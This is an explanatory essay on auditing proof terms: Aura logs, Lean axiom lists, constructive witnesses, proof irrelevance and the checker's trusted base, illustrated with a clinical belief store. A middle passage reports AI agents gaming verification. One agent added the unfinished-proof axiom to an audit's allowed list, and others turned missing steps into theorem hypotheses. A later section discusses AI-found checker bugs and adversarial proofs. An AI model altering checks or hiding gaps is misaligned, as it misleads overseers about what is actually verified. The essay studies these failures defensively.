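bind z = rpc in return@[K] (z "hi" A sign(A, ReqRPC "hi"))
```

An auditor can check this in the same way as Ana's term, from the inside outwards:

```
z                                : for all x and A, A says ReqRPC x → OkToRPC x
z "hi" A                         : A says ReqRPC "hi" → OkToRPC "hi"
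z "hi" A sign(A, ReqRPC "hi")    : OkToRPC "hi"
return@[K] (z "hi" A sign(...))  : K says OkToRPC "hi"
```

The kernel requires the last line before it makes the call. To check the proof, the auditor needs the rules and a way to verify signatures, but not the application or its source code. If the checker accepts the proof, the auditor knows that the policy permitted the call, but not whether the policy was sensible.

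Because nobody can forge A's signature, the auditor can also hold A responsible for the request, assuming A sent it. Vaughan and colleagues leave authentication out of their model, and without it somebody else could submit a copy of a request that A signed earlier.

A log can save space by storing only A's cryptographic signature, without the text A signed. The auditor can still check such a proof against a given proposition, but can't feasibly work out the proposition from the proof alone. The log should therefore keep the claimed type with each term.

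Re-checking a large body of mathematics takes much longer than re-checking one request. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The build covered 175,187 files and took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. Much of the time in a build is spent constructing the proof terms from source files. Lean's lean4checker tool avoids that work by reading the finished terms from disk and only passing them through the checker again.

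### Listing the premises

A program lists the premises of a term by looking up the definition of each name in it, then of each name in those definitions, until it reaches names that have no definition. From `d2` it reaches `r2` and `d1`, and from `d1` it reaches `r1`, `e1` and `e2`.

In Lean, a constant without a definition is called an axiom, and the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a proof uses. Lean's *Axioms* explains that the list includes axioms used only through other proofs. If someone entered Ana's whole context in Lean as axioms, the list for `d2` would contain the four premise constants as well as names such as `Person` and `ana`, which also have no definitions.

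A finished mathematical proof in Lean normally uses at most three axioms. They let a proof treat equivalent propositions as equal, choose an element from any non-empty type, and treat related elements as equal when forming a quotient. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks anyone who claims a proof to confirm that the list of axioms it uses contains no others. If the proof is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove any proposition.

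Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) made this listing part of an automatic audit in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to formalise a theorem about testing two parties who share quantum entanglement. A landmark result in complexity theory depends on this theorem. Each time Lean built the library, it checked 68 assertions that a declaration used only the standard axioms and 228 that a declaration used no unfinished proof, and the build failed if any assertion failed.

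On 20 May 2026 an agent trying to repair a failing build added the axiom for unfinished proofs to two of the audit's lists of expected axioms. Another audit detected the change fourteen minutes later, and the change never reached the main version of the library. The proof's own list of axioms was correct throughout, but the agent had changed what the audit compared it with. An auditor should therefore keep the list of permitted premises where the system that writes the proofs can't edit it.

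A list of axioms also omits any assumption that is part of the conclusion. The term `λh. r2 ana h` uses only the premise constant `r2`, and its type is `BleedRisk ana → Avoid ana ibuprofen`. Someone who read only the list might think that `r2` alone showed that Ana should avoid ibuprofen. Lu and colleagues had this problem on a large scale. On 29 April only one theorem in their library still had an explicit gap in its proof, but 114 of the 283 target declarations were not fully formalised. Agents had sometimes made a proof pass by turning a missing step into a hypothesis of the theorem. The team responded with programs that search theorem statements for suspicious hypotheses, such as one that closely resembles the conclusion.

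*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) checks the proofs in statistics papers by having AI agents translate each paper's own arguments into Lean. Any result that the paper cites or uses without proof becomes a named hypothesis of the Lean theorem, never an axiom. A label records where the result came from, for example whether the paper cited it, asserted it or used it without stating it. The axiom list should then contain only Lean's three standard axioms, and anyone who reads the theorem can see what else it assumes.

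She and Wang compared KAPPA with the same language model working directly in Lean, on 23 results from three published papers. KAPPA listed every input that its verdicts rested on. Six of the direct model's verdicts relied on an unmentioned assumption, covered a narrower statement than the paper's, or included steps without Lean evidence. The comparison is small, and AI agents did the grading, though they followed written rules and She and Wang checked their work.

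A belief store could follow either convention. Premise constants keep the types short, but an auditor has to run the listing to see them. Named hypotheses appear in every conclusion, but each later proof that uses the conclusion has to supply them again, which would be tedious in a store with thousands of patient records. A reasonable compromise is to declare records and guidelines as premise constants and use named hypotheses for anything the system assumed to complete a proof.

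### Tracing a conclusion to a faulty rule

Vaughan and colleagues' longer example is a file system in which the owner of a file decides who may read it, overwrite it or append to it. One of the kernel's rules, `delegate`, says that a user may open a file in a given mode if the owner allows it. Another lets a user with separate permissions to read and to write open a file for both at once. An administrator might then add this rule by mistake:

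```
bad : K says (for all A, B and f,
              B says Allow A READ f → B says Allow A APPEND f →
              B says Allow A READWRITE f)
```

Under this rule, anyone with permission to read a file and add to the end of it can also change what is already there. Suppose Alice has given Bob those two permissions for her diary. Bob can now open it for rewriting, but only by submitting a proof such as

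```
bind d = delegate in bind w = bad in
  return@[K] (d Bob Alice READWRITE "diary" req own (w Bob Alice "diary" s1 s2))
```

Here `req` is Bob's signed request, `own` is the kernel's statement that Alice owns the diary, and `s1` and `s2` are Alice's signed permissions. The proof is valid under the rules, so the kernel logs it and opens the file.

When Alice complains, the auditor looks up the entry. The term shows that Alice signed permissions to read and to append but never signed one to rewrite. That permission came from `bad`. The auditor can then find every other access that used `bad` by searching the log for terms that contain it. Alternatively, the auditor can delete `bad` from the context and recheck the whole log. The entries that now fail are the ones that used the rule, though some of those accesses may have been permissible for another reason.

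The auditor still has to decide that `bad` is the mistake rather than `delegate`, because both are rules of the same kind and nothing in the term marks either as wrong. Vaughan and colleagues also discuss a rule by which permission to overwrite a file includes permission to append to it. Some users would find this convenient, but others might want to let a colleague replace a file without being able to add to it, and for them the rule is wrong. The log can show how often people rely on the rule, but users have to decide whether it suits them.

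A faulty rule that nobody uses leaves no trace in the log, and neither does a rule that is too strict, because the proofs it blocks never succeed. Vaughan and colleagues therefore suggest logging rejected proofs as well. The log also doesn't prevent damage, since Bob may already have rewritten the diary by the time the auditor finds `bad`.

An auditor can also trace a true conclusion back to a false premise. One of the papers that She and Wang wrote to test KAPPA contains a lemma that the sample variance of a set of numbers is at most the average of their squares. The lemma is false, because the numbers 1 and −1 have a sample variance of 2 but the average of their squares is 1. A corollary uses the lemma to derive a true result, that the sample variance is at most 2 when all the numbers lie between −1 and 1. KAPPA refuted the lemma and reported that the proof doesn't establish the corollary,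 but it didn't call the corollary false. An auditor who finds a false premise should likewise treat the conclusions that used it as unsupported until somebody finds another proof.

### Normalising a logged proof

Suppose the auditor of the remote procedure calls now finds this entry:

```
(λx. λy. x)
  (bind z = rpc in return@[K] (z "ab" B sign(B, ReqRPC "ab")))
  sign(C, ReqRPC "cd")
```

It is a valid proof of `K says OkToRPC "ab"`, and it contains signatures from both B and C, so it isn't obvious which of them is responsible for the call. The function on the first line takes two inputs and returns the first. Putting the first input in place of x gives

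```
(λy. bind z = rpc in return@[K] (z "ab" B sign(B, ReqRPC "ab")))
  sign(C, ReqRPC "cd")
```

There is no y in the body of this function, so the next step discards C's signature:

```
bind z = rpc in return@[K] (z "ab" B sign(B, ReqRPC "ab"))
```

The only signatures left in this normal form are B's and the kernel's own on the rule `rpc`, so the auditor can hold B accountable for the call.

The answer is fair to B only if it doesn't depend on how the auditor simplifies the proof. A long term may contain many detours, and two auditors could remove them in different orders. Vaughan and colleagues proved two theorems that together guarantee the same result. Strong normalisation means that every order of simplification ends. Confluence means that if two auditors start from the same term and reach different ones, further steps can bring both to a common term. Once each auditor has reached a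 normal form, where no steps remain, the two terms must already be identical and so contain the same signatures. A further lemma shows that simplification never adds a signature, so everyone who appears in the normal form also appears in the original.

The proof of strong normalisation translates Aura's proofs into an older system, the calculus of constructions with pairs, in which every simplification was already known to end. The translation turns steps in Aura into steps in that system, so an endless simplification in Aura would produce an endless one there. The proof of confluence then shows that if two different single steps are possible from the same term, both results can be simplified to a common term. This is enough for confluence because every simplification ends.

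Each proof has one set of signatures, but the same conclusion can have several proofs with different sets. If D had also signed a request for "ab", the application could have submitted a proof with D's signature instead, and D would have appeared in the normal form. The log records which proof the application submitted.

The proof didn't need C's signature, but the signature may be the most important part of the log entry. If the application is supposed to submit only proofs in normal form, the signature is a sign that it malfunctioned. If C isn't supposed to sign requests like "cd", C has broken a rule that isn't part of the policy written in Aura. A log that kept only normal forms would have lost this evidence. The system should therefore log each proof as it arrives and let auditors compute the normal form separately, which also avoids storing normal forms that are much longer than the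 originals.

*Evidence-based Audit* presents a design and theorems, but no measurements of how large the logs become or how well auditors work with them. Vaughan and colleagues were still implementing Aura when they wrote it. They say it is unclear how large proofs would be in practice, and that administrators would need tools for searching the log. Jia and colleagues later described a prototype type checker and interpreter, along with machine-checked proofs that Aura's type system is sound and that type checking always gives an answer.

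### Premises a conclusion could do without

The premises in a valid term are sufficient for its conclusion, but some may be unnecessary. In one of She and Wang's test papers, the proof of a corollary cites an earlier lemma that it doesn't need. KAPPA first included the lemma as a hypothesis, then traced which hypotheses the Lean proof used. The lemma was not among them, so KAPPA reported the corollary as verified without conditions.

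Normalising can shorten the list, as it did with C's signature, but it doesn't always remove everything unnecessary. Suppose a registration form adds a premise to Ana's store:

```
e6 : Smoker ana ∨ NonSmoker ana
```

The system could now reason by cases, using `d2` in each case to conclude that Ana should avoid ibuprofen whether or not she smokes. This proof uses `e6`, although smoking is irrelevant. Removing detours doesn't eliminate `e6`, because choosing between the cases requires a tag showing which one is true, and a premise constant has no tag. An extra rule could remove a choice between cases when one branch never uses its assumption. Aura has a similar rule, which deletes a `bind` if nothing uses the statement it opens.

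No collection of such rules can always find the shortest list. A premise is necessary only if the conclusion has no proof without it, and Church showed that no mechanical procedure can always tell whether such a proof exists. Deleting the premise and re-checking the term isn't enough either, because even if the check fails, the conclusion may have another proof that doesn't use the premise.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis led to a dispute over this point. Nielsen, a critic, noticed that a condition with a geometric name was defined as True, and argued that this made the proof empty. Schiller used a program to follow every name that the proof mentions, directly or indirectly. It reached 1,478,219 theorems, definitions and other constants. The trivial condition was among them, and the only axioms were the three standard ones. The proof establishes the condition and passes it along but,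 as far as the program could detect, never uses any information from it.

Schiller does not conclude that the condition could be removed, since nobody had rebuilt the proof without it. But Nielsen's objection fails either way, because a step that proves something trivial doesn't support the argument or weaken its other steps. A list of everything a proof mentions is useful to an auditor mainly for ruling out dependencies. If a discredited guideline isn't on the list, the proof doesn't depend on it. Somebody has to look more closely at a guideline that is listed, because a proof can mention something without needing it.

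### Trust in the checker

All of this assumes that the checker accepts only valid terms. Under the de Bruijn criterion, an auditor has to trust only one small program, but that program can still have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) uses the term "soundness bug" for a bug in Lean's checker that allows a proof of a false statement. Such bugs are rare, but people found several in 2026, often with the help of AI.

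According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a bug on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of a language model. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the checker. Six days later they fixed a more serious bug in how the checker handled certain complicated type definitions. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later version fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the checker.

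Ramana Kumar used the bug fixed on 28 July to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the false proof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and that a single proof could exploit both.

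Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidents than against attacks. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in two checkers, but someone looking for bugs can find one in each and exploit both in one proof term. This matters for a belief store if an AI system writes the proof terms, especially if its training rewarded it for getting them accepted.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and checking them with a tool called comparator. The auditor first writes a trusted file containing the statement to be proved. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and exports the proof term. Outside that environment, it confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the auditor's and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest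 mode, it also runs several independently written checkers. Lean now comes with two formally verified checkers. The auditor still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the isolation holds, that no bug or combination of bugs defeats every checker, and that the trusted file contains the right statement.

A belief store has two further protections. Because it keeps the proof terms, its owner can run them all through the corrected checker after a bug is found and see whether any relied on the bug. If the store recorded only that each proof had been checked, the owner would have to find every proof again. Many stores can also use a much simpler logic than Lean's. Ana's terms use only functions, pairs and tagged alternatives, so a checker for them could leave out the type definitions that the false Collatz proof relied on.

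## When does a proof term fail to contain the object or the steps?

A doctor treating Ana for a bleed needs to know which blood thinner she takes, because different thinners have different antidotes. The belief store may hold a valid proof that she takes a blood thinner. Whether the proof term also identifies the drug depends on the premises, the axioms and the way the system treats proofs.

### What a constructive proof promises

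Ana's proof terms follow the rules of constructive, or intuitionistic, logic. In this logic, a closed proof (one that depends on no assumptions) of "A or B" normalises to a tagged proof of one side. A closed proof of "there is an x such that B x" normalises to a pair containing a witness. These are the disjunction and existence properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, Kurt Gödel observed the disjunction property for propositional logic in 1932, Gentzen established it for predicate logic, and Stephen Kleene proved that constructive arithmetic has both properties.

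The statement that Ana takes a thinner has the proof term `⟨warfarin, ⟨e1, e2⟩⟩`, in which the witness is plain to see. Other proofs of the same statement may hide it. Suppose the store has a general lemma that a patient who takes a particular thinner takes some thinner:

```
g  :=  λp. λd. λt. λk. ⟨d, ⟨t, k⟩⟩
```

The term `g ana warfarin e1 e2` isn't a pair, but four steps of normalisation turn it into `⟨warfarin, ⟨e1, e2⟩⟩`.

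Normalisation isn't always quick. In *The Complexity of the Disjunction and Existence Properties in Intuitionistic Logic*, Buss and Mints (1999) showed that in propositional logic a program can turn a proof of "A or B" into a proof of one side in polynomial time. For predicate logic, they showed that the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the proof. An auditor may therefore know that a term determines a witness without being able to compute the witness.

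### Premises that leave the choice open

Strictly, the promise covers only closed proofs, and a belief store has few of those, because its terms contain premise constants. The constants `e1` and `e2` do no harm, since the witness doesn't come from them. But suppose the clinic has withdrawn `e1`, and all it has instead is a discharge letter according to which Ana takes either warfarin or apixaban, another thinner:

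```
apixaban  : Drug
e7        : Takes ana warfarin ∨ Takes ana apixaban
e8        : Thinner apixaban
```

The store can still prove that she takes a thinner, by cases:

```
case e7 of
  left h   →  ⟨warfarin, ⟨h, e2⟩⟩
  right k  →  ⟨apixaban, ⟨k, e8⟩⟩
```

The checker accepts this term, but normalisation can't choose a branch because `e7`, like `e6` from the registration form, has no tag. Lean's documentation shows the same effect with numbers. If someone adds a second zero as an axiom, then 4 plus the sum of that zero and 2 reduces to a term with 2 on the outside and an unfinished addition inside, because no rule defines addition for the new zero.

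The term narrows the drug down to two. That is enough to derive `BleedRisk ana`, which follows in either case, but not enough to pick an antidote. If the letter had read only "on a blood thinner", the proof would contain no candidates. It would be just the name of a premise constant whose type is the whole "there is" statement.

Ronald Harrop found a condition on premises that prevents this. Harvey Mudd College's *Predicate Logic* defines a Harrop formula as any of the following:

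- an atomic statement, such as `Takes ana warfarin`
- `B → D`, where D is a Harrop formula and B is any formula
- "for all x, D", where D is a Harrop formula
- `D1 ∧ D2`, where both parts are Harrop formulas

A Harrop formula may have "or" and "there is" in the condition of a rule but not in its conclusion. If every premise is a Harrop formula and "A or B" follows from them constructively, then A follows or B follows. If "there is an x such that B x" follows, then B x also follows for some particular object x. Harrop's 1960 paper built on an earlier result of the same kind for arithmetic without extra premises.

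| Premise | Harrop formula? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `e1 : Takes ana warfarin` | yes | atomic |
| for all p, (Takes p warfarin ∨ Takes p apixaban) → BleedRisk p | yes | "or" is only in the condition |
| `e4 : BleedRisk ana → False` | yes | a negation delivers only False |
| `e7 : Takes ana warfarin ∨ Takes ana apixaban` | no | delivers an "or" |
| for all p, BleedRisk p → there is a d such that Takes p d | no | delivers a "there is" |

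Datalog's basic rules all satisfy the condition, so a store that uses only such rules never has this problem.

To get a witness from a given term, the auditor also needs the premises to be consistent. A proof from contradictory premises can show that a suitable drug exists without mentioning any drug. Harrop's theorem still holds in that case, but only because every statement about every drug is then provable. Coquand, Danielsson and colleagues (2013), in *Negative consistent axioms can be postulated without loss of canonicity*, proved that if someone adds consistent axioms of the form "not B" to Martin-Löf's type theory, every closed term for a natural number still reduces to a numeral. Such an axiom could block the reduction only if the normal form applied it to a proof of B, but then the axioms would prove False and so be inconsistent.

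A clinic could force the discharge letter into this shape by recording only that Ana doesn't avoid both drugs:

```
e7' : ((Takes ana warfarin → False) ∧ (Takes ana apixaban → False)) → False
```

This is a Harrop formula, but it is too weak. From `e7'` the store can prove that `BleedRisk ana` isn't false, but it can't prove `BleedRisk ana`, which `r2` needs, so the warning about ibuprofen would disappear. It seems better to keep `e7` and have the store flag any "there is" conclusion whose normal form isn't a pair, so that somebody knows to ring the pharmacy.

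### Existence proved by classical axioms

Even a store with impeccable premises can lose its witnesses if its logic is classical. Suppose a guideline has these two rules about painkillers, and the store also has the law of excluded middle as an axiom:

```
r4 : for all p, BleedRisk p → Safe p paracetamol
r5 : for all p, (BleedRisk p → False) → Safe p ibuprofen
em : for all propositions P, P ∨ (P → False)
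```

Ben is a new patient, and the clinic has no records for him. The store can nevertheless prove that some drug is safe for him:

```
case em (BleedRisk ben) of
  left h   →  ⟨paracetamol, r4 ben h⟩
  right k  →  ⟨ibuprofen, r5 ben k⟩
```

If the guideline is true, the conclusion is true but not something anyone can act on. Constructive logic doesn't prove `em`, the law of excluded middle. If it did, then by the disjunction property it would have to prove or refute every statement, including those about patients we have no information on.

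The axiom of choice makes a missing object harder to notice. Lean's version, `Classical.choice`, takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element. Applied to a proof `h` that a safe drug exists for Ben, it gives a term of type `Drug`, here called `choose h`, and a proof that this drug is safe. The store could then hold a pair that begins with `choose h` and looks as if it contains a witness, but `choose h` never reduces to `paracetamol` or `ibuprofen`. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* calls such an object noncomputable. An auditor therefore has to normalise the first part of the pair and check whether the result is the name of a drug.

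Looking for `Classical.choice` in the axiom list is a cruder test, because the axiom can appear there even if the witness doesn't depend on it. Lean's documentation gives the function `nextOdd`, which returns a number if it is odd and the next number if it is even, along with a proof that the result is right. The function depends on all three standard axioms but still returns 5 when given 4, because only the proof uses them. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, allows the three axioms at the level it calls kernel verification and lists constructivity among the things this level doesn't guarantee.

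Some classical proofs do contain a witness that a program can extract. Griffin's *A Formulae-as-Types Notion of Control* (1990) extended the Curry–Howard correspondence to classical proofs using control operators, which let a program save its place and jump back to it later. When run with these operators, `em (BleedRisk ben)` first returns the right-hand answer, that Ben is not at risk, with a function `k`. If `k` ever receives a proof that Ben is at risk, the program jumps back to the choice and returns the left-hand answer with that proof.

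This is dangerous for Ben. The program's first answer is ibuprofen, and the program never revises it, because `r5` is a premise constant and never runs `k`. The method is dependable when a calculation can check the answer. If the statement is that a number exists with some property arithmetic can test, a program can test the number it gets, then jump back and try again if the number is wrong.

Harvey Friedman's 1978 translation handles the same statements by rewriting the proof. Let E stand for "there is a y such that A y", where A is a property we can check by calculation.

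1. Turn the classical proof of E into a constructive proof of `(E → False) → False`. Gödel and Gentzen had shown how to do this in arithmetic.
2. Replace False with E throughout the proof, which now proves `(E → E) → E`. (The full method also adjusts the basic statements.)
3. Apply the result to `λe. e`, which proves `E → E`. This gives a constructive proof of E, and normalising it produces a witness.

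More generally, classical and constructive arithmetic prove the same statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)" when A contains no quantifiers ("for all" or "there is"), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

The restriction on A is essential. Classical logic proves that for every computer program there is a number that is 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. If every classical proof of this kind yielded a method for finding the number, that method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. Whether a drug is safe for Ben isn't a matter of arithmetic, so an auditor can get at most the pair of candidates from his proof. Herbrand's theorem, from 1930, guarantees a finite list of candidates for simple "there is" statements proved in classical logic from general rules such as `r4` and `r5`.

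A store can avoid these problems by excluding classical axioms, but it would lose much existing mathematics, since a large part of Mathlib relies on choice. Sometimes a weaker axiom is enough. Coquand and colleagues describe several proofs that had assumed that functions with equal outputs are equal, but needed only the double negation of this assumption, which leaves numerals computable. For most stores, though, the arrangement in `nextOdd` is more practical, because it allows classical axioms in the proof that an object is suitable but not in the object's definition.

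### When a program may not look at the reason

Suppose the clinic has restored `e1` and also has the laboratory result `e3 : BleedRisk ana`. It wants a program that takes a proof of `BleedRisk ana` and returns the department to contact. The program should return the pharmacy for `r1 ana warfarin e1 e2` and the laboratory for `e3`.

Nobody can write this program in Lean if `BleedRisk ana` is in Prop. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal (proof irrelevance), and a function must return equal results for equal inputs. Lean therefore prevents programs, with some exceptions, from taking a proof in Prop apart to produce data. The restriction also applies to witnesses, so a program can't extract `warfarin` from a proof that Ana takes a thinner, even if the proof is `⟨warfarin, ⟨e1, e2⟩⟩`.

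Other type theories offer this as an option. Propositional truncation turns a type A into a proposition whose only content is that A has an element. A program may use the hidden element only if the program's result can't depend on which element it was.

Proof irrelevance doesn't erase the stored text, so an auditor who opens the file can still read both terms. But programs inside the system can't distinguish them, and neither can any tool that uses the system's own equality to compare justifications. A store that removed duplicates this way would keep one reason for `BleedRisk ana` and delete the other, a mistake that truth maintenance systems avoided in 1979.

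Another option is to compare normal forms, but this works less well in Lean than in theory. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) wrote five proofs that there are infinitely many primes, for a small checker without proof irrelevance. Three were versions of Euclid's argument. Two of these, a direct version and one that first proved a lemma, had the same normal form, but the third, which spelled out one step in more detail, had a different one. Among 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, differently written versions of the same argument never had the same normal form. Comparing everything that each proof depends on, directly or indirectly, best matched Nikolaou's own ranking of the proofs. Nikolaou based that ranking on a mathematician's sense of "the same argument" and leaves a survey of other mathematicians' judgments for later.

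Comparing witnesses can also mislead in the other direction, because different proofs can return the same witness. One of the five proofs was Hillel Furstenberg's, from 1955, which uses topology and shares almost no vocabulary with Euclid's. Nikolaou ran both on finite lists of primes to find a prime missing from each list. For the list 2 and 7, Euclid's method multiplies them, adds 1 to get 15 and returns the smallest prime factor of 15, which is 3. Furstenberg's proof returned the same prime as Euclid's on the lists tested. To run the proofs, Nikolaou had to supply a small program for each lemma they cited, because the lemmas, like premise constants, had no bodies to execute.

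The usual remedy is to keep anything that matters outside Prop. In Lean, the type

```
{ d : Drug // Takes ana d ∧ Thinner d }
```

contains pairs of a drug and a proof about it. The drug is ordinary data, so a program can read it, and proof irrelevance applies only to the second part. The clinic could likewise define a data type of reasons for a bleeding risk, with one form for drugs and another for laboratory results. This requires its designers to decide in advance which differences matter. It also means that two records with the same conclusion and different reasons are no longer interchangeable, so every program that uses them has to handle both.

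A more radical remedy is a type theory without built-in proof irrelevance. Will, Brown and Fuchs (2026), in *Eigenius*, describe a database of scientific claims with its own type theory of this kind, EigenTT, and they used Lean to prove theorems about it. Mickus and Petkevičius class the system with "modified proof-relevant kernels", but it isn't a modified version of Lean's kernel. EigenTT's checker treats two proofs of the same proposition as different terms. Proof irrelevance is available only as an axiom, so if a proof uses it to treat two justifications as equal, the axiom appears in the proof term, where an auditor can find it.

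The database can't simply translate Lean proofs into its own logic, EigenTT. A Lean proof may type-check only because Lean counts two proofs as equal, and EigenTT would reject that step. Eigenius therefore stores each Lean proof as a sealed file and runs a separate Lean checker on it. The database can confirm that the proof is valid, but it can't use its own logic to examine the proof's contents. Unlike Ana's simple logic, EigenTT also has no unconditional guarantee that type checking always ends. Will and colleagues proved that it does, but they assumed that every well-typed term is strongly normalising, which nobody has yet proved for the whole system.

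### When the term records only the answer "true"

Suppose Ana takes twelve drugs and the store has a table of dangerous combinations. To prove that no two of her drugs interact, a program could check all 66 pairs. Lean has a tactic for this, a command that builds a proof term, called `decide`. It works for any proposition with a decision procedure, which is a program that returns either a proof of the proposition or a proof of its negation. If P is the statement about Ana's drugs, the resulting term is essentially

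```
of_decide_eq_true (rfl : decide P = true)
```

Here `rfl` proves that the two sides of an equation reduce to the same value, and `of_decide_eq_true` turns a proof that `decide P` equals `true` into a proof of P. The term contains none of the 66 comparisons. The checker carries them out each time it confirms that `decide P` reduces to `true`, but nothing records them.

This only works if the procedure can run. Classical logic provides a decision procedure for every proposition, by excluded middle. The Lean Language Reference gives an example in which `decide` is run with this procedure on an unknown proposition. The calculation stops at `Classical.choice`, and Lean reports an error.

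Long calculations are slow in the checker, so Lean also offers `native_decide` (now also `decide +native`), which compiles the procedure and runs it as an ordinary program. Lean changed how it records the result in 2026. The older mechanism, which Miller and Wieser (2025) discuss, applied a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and the checker ran the compiled program to get the answer. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that the tactic would instead run the program itself and, if the answer was "true", add an axiom asserting that particular answer. This took effect in Lean 4.29, and version 4.35 removed the old axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, which had marked proofs that relied on the compiler.

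Breitner's example of a new entry in the axiom list, from a related tactic called `bv_decide`, is

```
bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

In effect, each native calculation now becomes a premise constant, so an auditor can see which calculations a proof relied on and find the tactic that ran each one. But the checker no longer runs any of them. If a bug in the compiler makes the program return "true" for a false statement, the store gains a false premise, and every independent checker will accept the proofs that use it. An audit script that searched only for the old axiom names would miss the new ones, but one that permits only the three standard axioms would catch them.

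Avoiding native calculation has a drawback too, since the proof can need more memory than the machine has. Mickus and Petkevičius describe an AI-assisted attempt to formalise a faster way to multiply large numbers, in which one proof checked a schedule of 17,926 steps without `native_decide`. Lean's checker accepted it in two and a half minutes, but the machine ran out of memory while saving the result, so they didn't count the proof as fully verified.

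The procedure could also preserve the steps by logging them. For Ana, it could list the 66 pairs with the table entry it consulted for each, and a doctor could read the list. A search through millions of cases would produce a log bigger than the rest of the store, and the auditor would need a program to check it. `bv_decide` does something similar with a certificate from an outside solver, but it checks the certificate with compiled code, so the result still enters the proof as an axiom.

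A store can also keep the analysis plan and the data instead of the steps. In Eigenius, a researcher submits a statistical analysis plan that contains no results, and the database computes them from a fixed copy of the data. Will and colleagues used this to recompute a 2019 cancer study published in *Nature*. All 52 derived conclusions held, but the calculations exposed four discrepancies in the paper, including a sample size of 54 that should have been 51 because some rows had missing values. An auditor can repeat such a calculation only while the data and working software still exist, and one analysis in this study needed a 187 MB table.

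## Can a person read a proof term and learn why the fact holds?

Ana's doctor could learn to read `r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)` in a few minutes. The term explains the advice as well as listing the evidence, because it includes the intermediate claim that Ana is at risk of bleeding. From that claim, the doctor could work out that another blood thinner, such as apixaban, would raise the same problem. The term `r0 ana e1`, from the store with a single rule about warfarin, is even easier to read, but it doesn't explain the advice or help the doctor with apixaban.

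### Why the most direct proof can be unreadable

Normalisation removes a proof's intermediate claims, but the resulting normal form is often far too long to read. If a proof uses each claim twice to prove the next, normalising doubles the number of copies of the first argument at every stage, as in the Datalog proof trees. After 300 stages there are more copies than atoms in the observable universe. Aryal found proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library, whose normal forms would be between 2^300 and 2^450 times as large as the proofs people wrote.

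Growth can be faster when the intermediate claims are themselves implications, because removing one detour can create another. Richard Statman in 1979 and V. P. Orevkov in 1982 showed that, for any fixed height, removing intermediate claims can lengthen some proof beyond a tower of exponentials of that height. A tower of height three is 2^(2^2), or 16, and a tower of height five has 19,729 digits. In *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, Buss (2012) showed that the height can equal, up to a constant, the nesting depth of the formulas in the original proof. If the claims are plain facts such as `BleedRisk ana`, the growth is at most a single exponential.

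In his 1984 paper *Don't Eliminate Cut*, the philosopher George Boolos gave an inference that can be derived in a few pages by first proving a handful of lemmas. Without the lemmas, any derivation would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

Boolos's related example from 1987 is easier to state. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised it. It uses a function on the positive whole numbers that grows very fast:

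```
f(1, x)      =  2x
f(n, 1)      =  2
f(n+1, x+1)  =  f(n, f(n+1, x))
```

Let f be a function for which f(2, x) is 2^x, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Suppose that 1 has some property D, and that x + 1 has D whenever x does. Then f(5, 5) has D. The direct proof starts at 1 and applies the rule once for each step up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in a standard system of first-order logic, which can describe numbers but not sets of numbers, every derivation of this conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

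If the logic allows sets, the proof fits in a page or two. Let N be the smallest set that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. The proof shows that f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too, so it has property D, as everything in N does. Ketland split this argument into fourteen lemmas, and Isabelle verified each one quickly. A reader of the lemmas learns that the conclusion holds because applying f to members of N always gives a member of N. Normalising the proof would remove the claims about sets and leave a first-order derivation with at least f(4, 4) symbols and no mention of N.

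### How much intermediate claims save in real proofs

Real proofs are far less extreme than Boolos's examples, but their intermediate claims still vary in how much they contribute to the proof. In October 2026, Aryal measured this in 96 projects, containing about 36,000 theorems, chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Aryal compared them mainly with mathlib, which hundreds of people wrote and reviewed, but also with two human research projects that, like OpenAI's, aim to prove particular results.

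The size of a proof term is the number of steps in it, counted as nodes when the term is drawn as a tree. Suppose a claim A has a ten-step proof p, and the goal is A ∧ (A ∧ A). Here are two proofs of it:

```
(λh. ⟨h, ⟨h, h⟩⟩) p        16 steps
⟨p, ⟨p, p⟩⟩                32 steps
```

The version with an intermediate claim has 16 steps: ten in p, one that introduces the claim, two that build the pairs and three that use h. Its cut compression is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its size without intermediate claims to its size as written, which is log₂(32/16), or 1 bit. In `(λh. left h) p`, which proves A ∨ B, the claim is used only once. This proof has 13 steps with the claim and 11 without it, so its cut compression is −0.24 bits.

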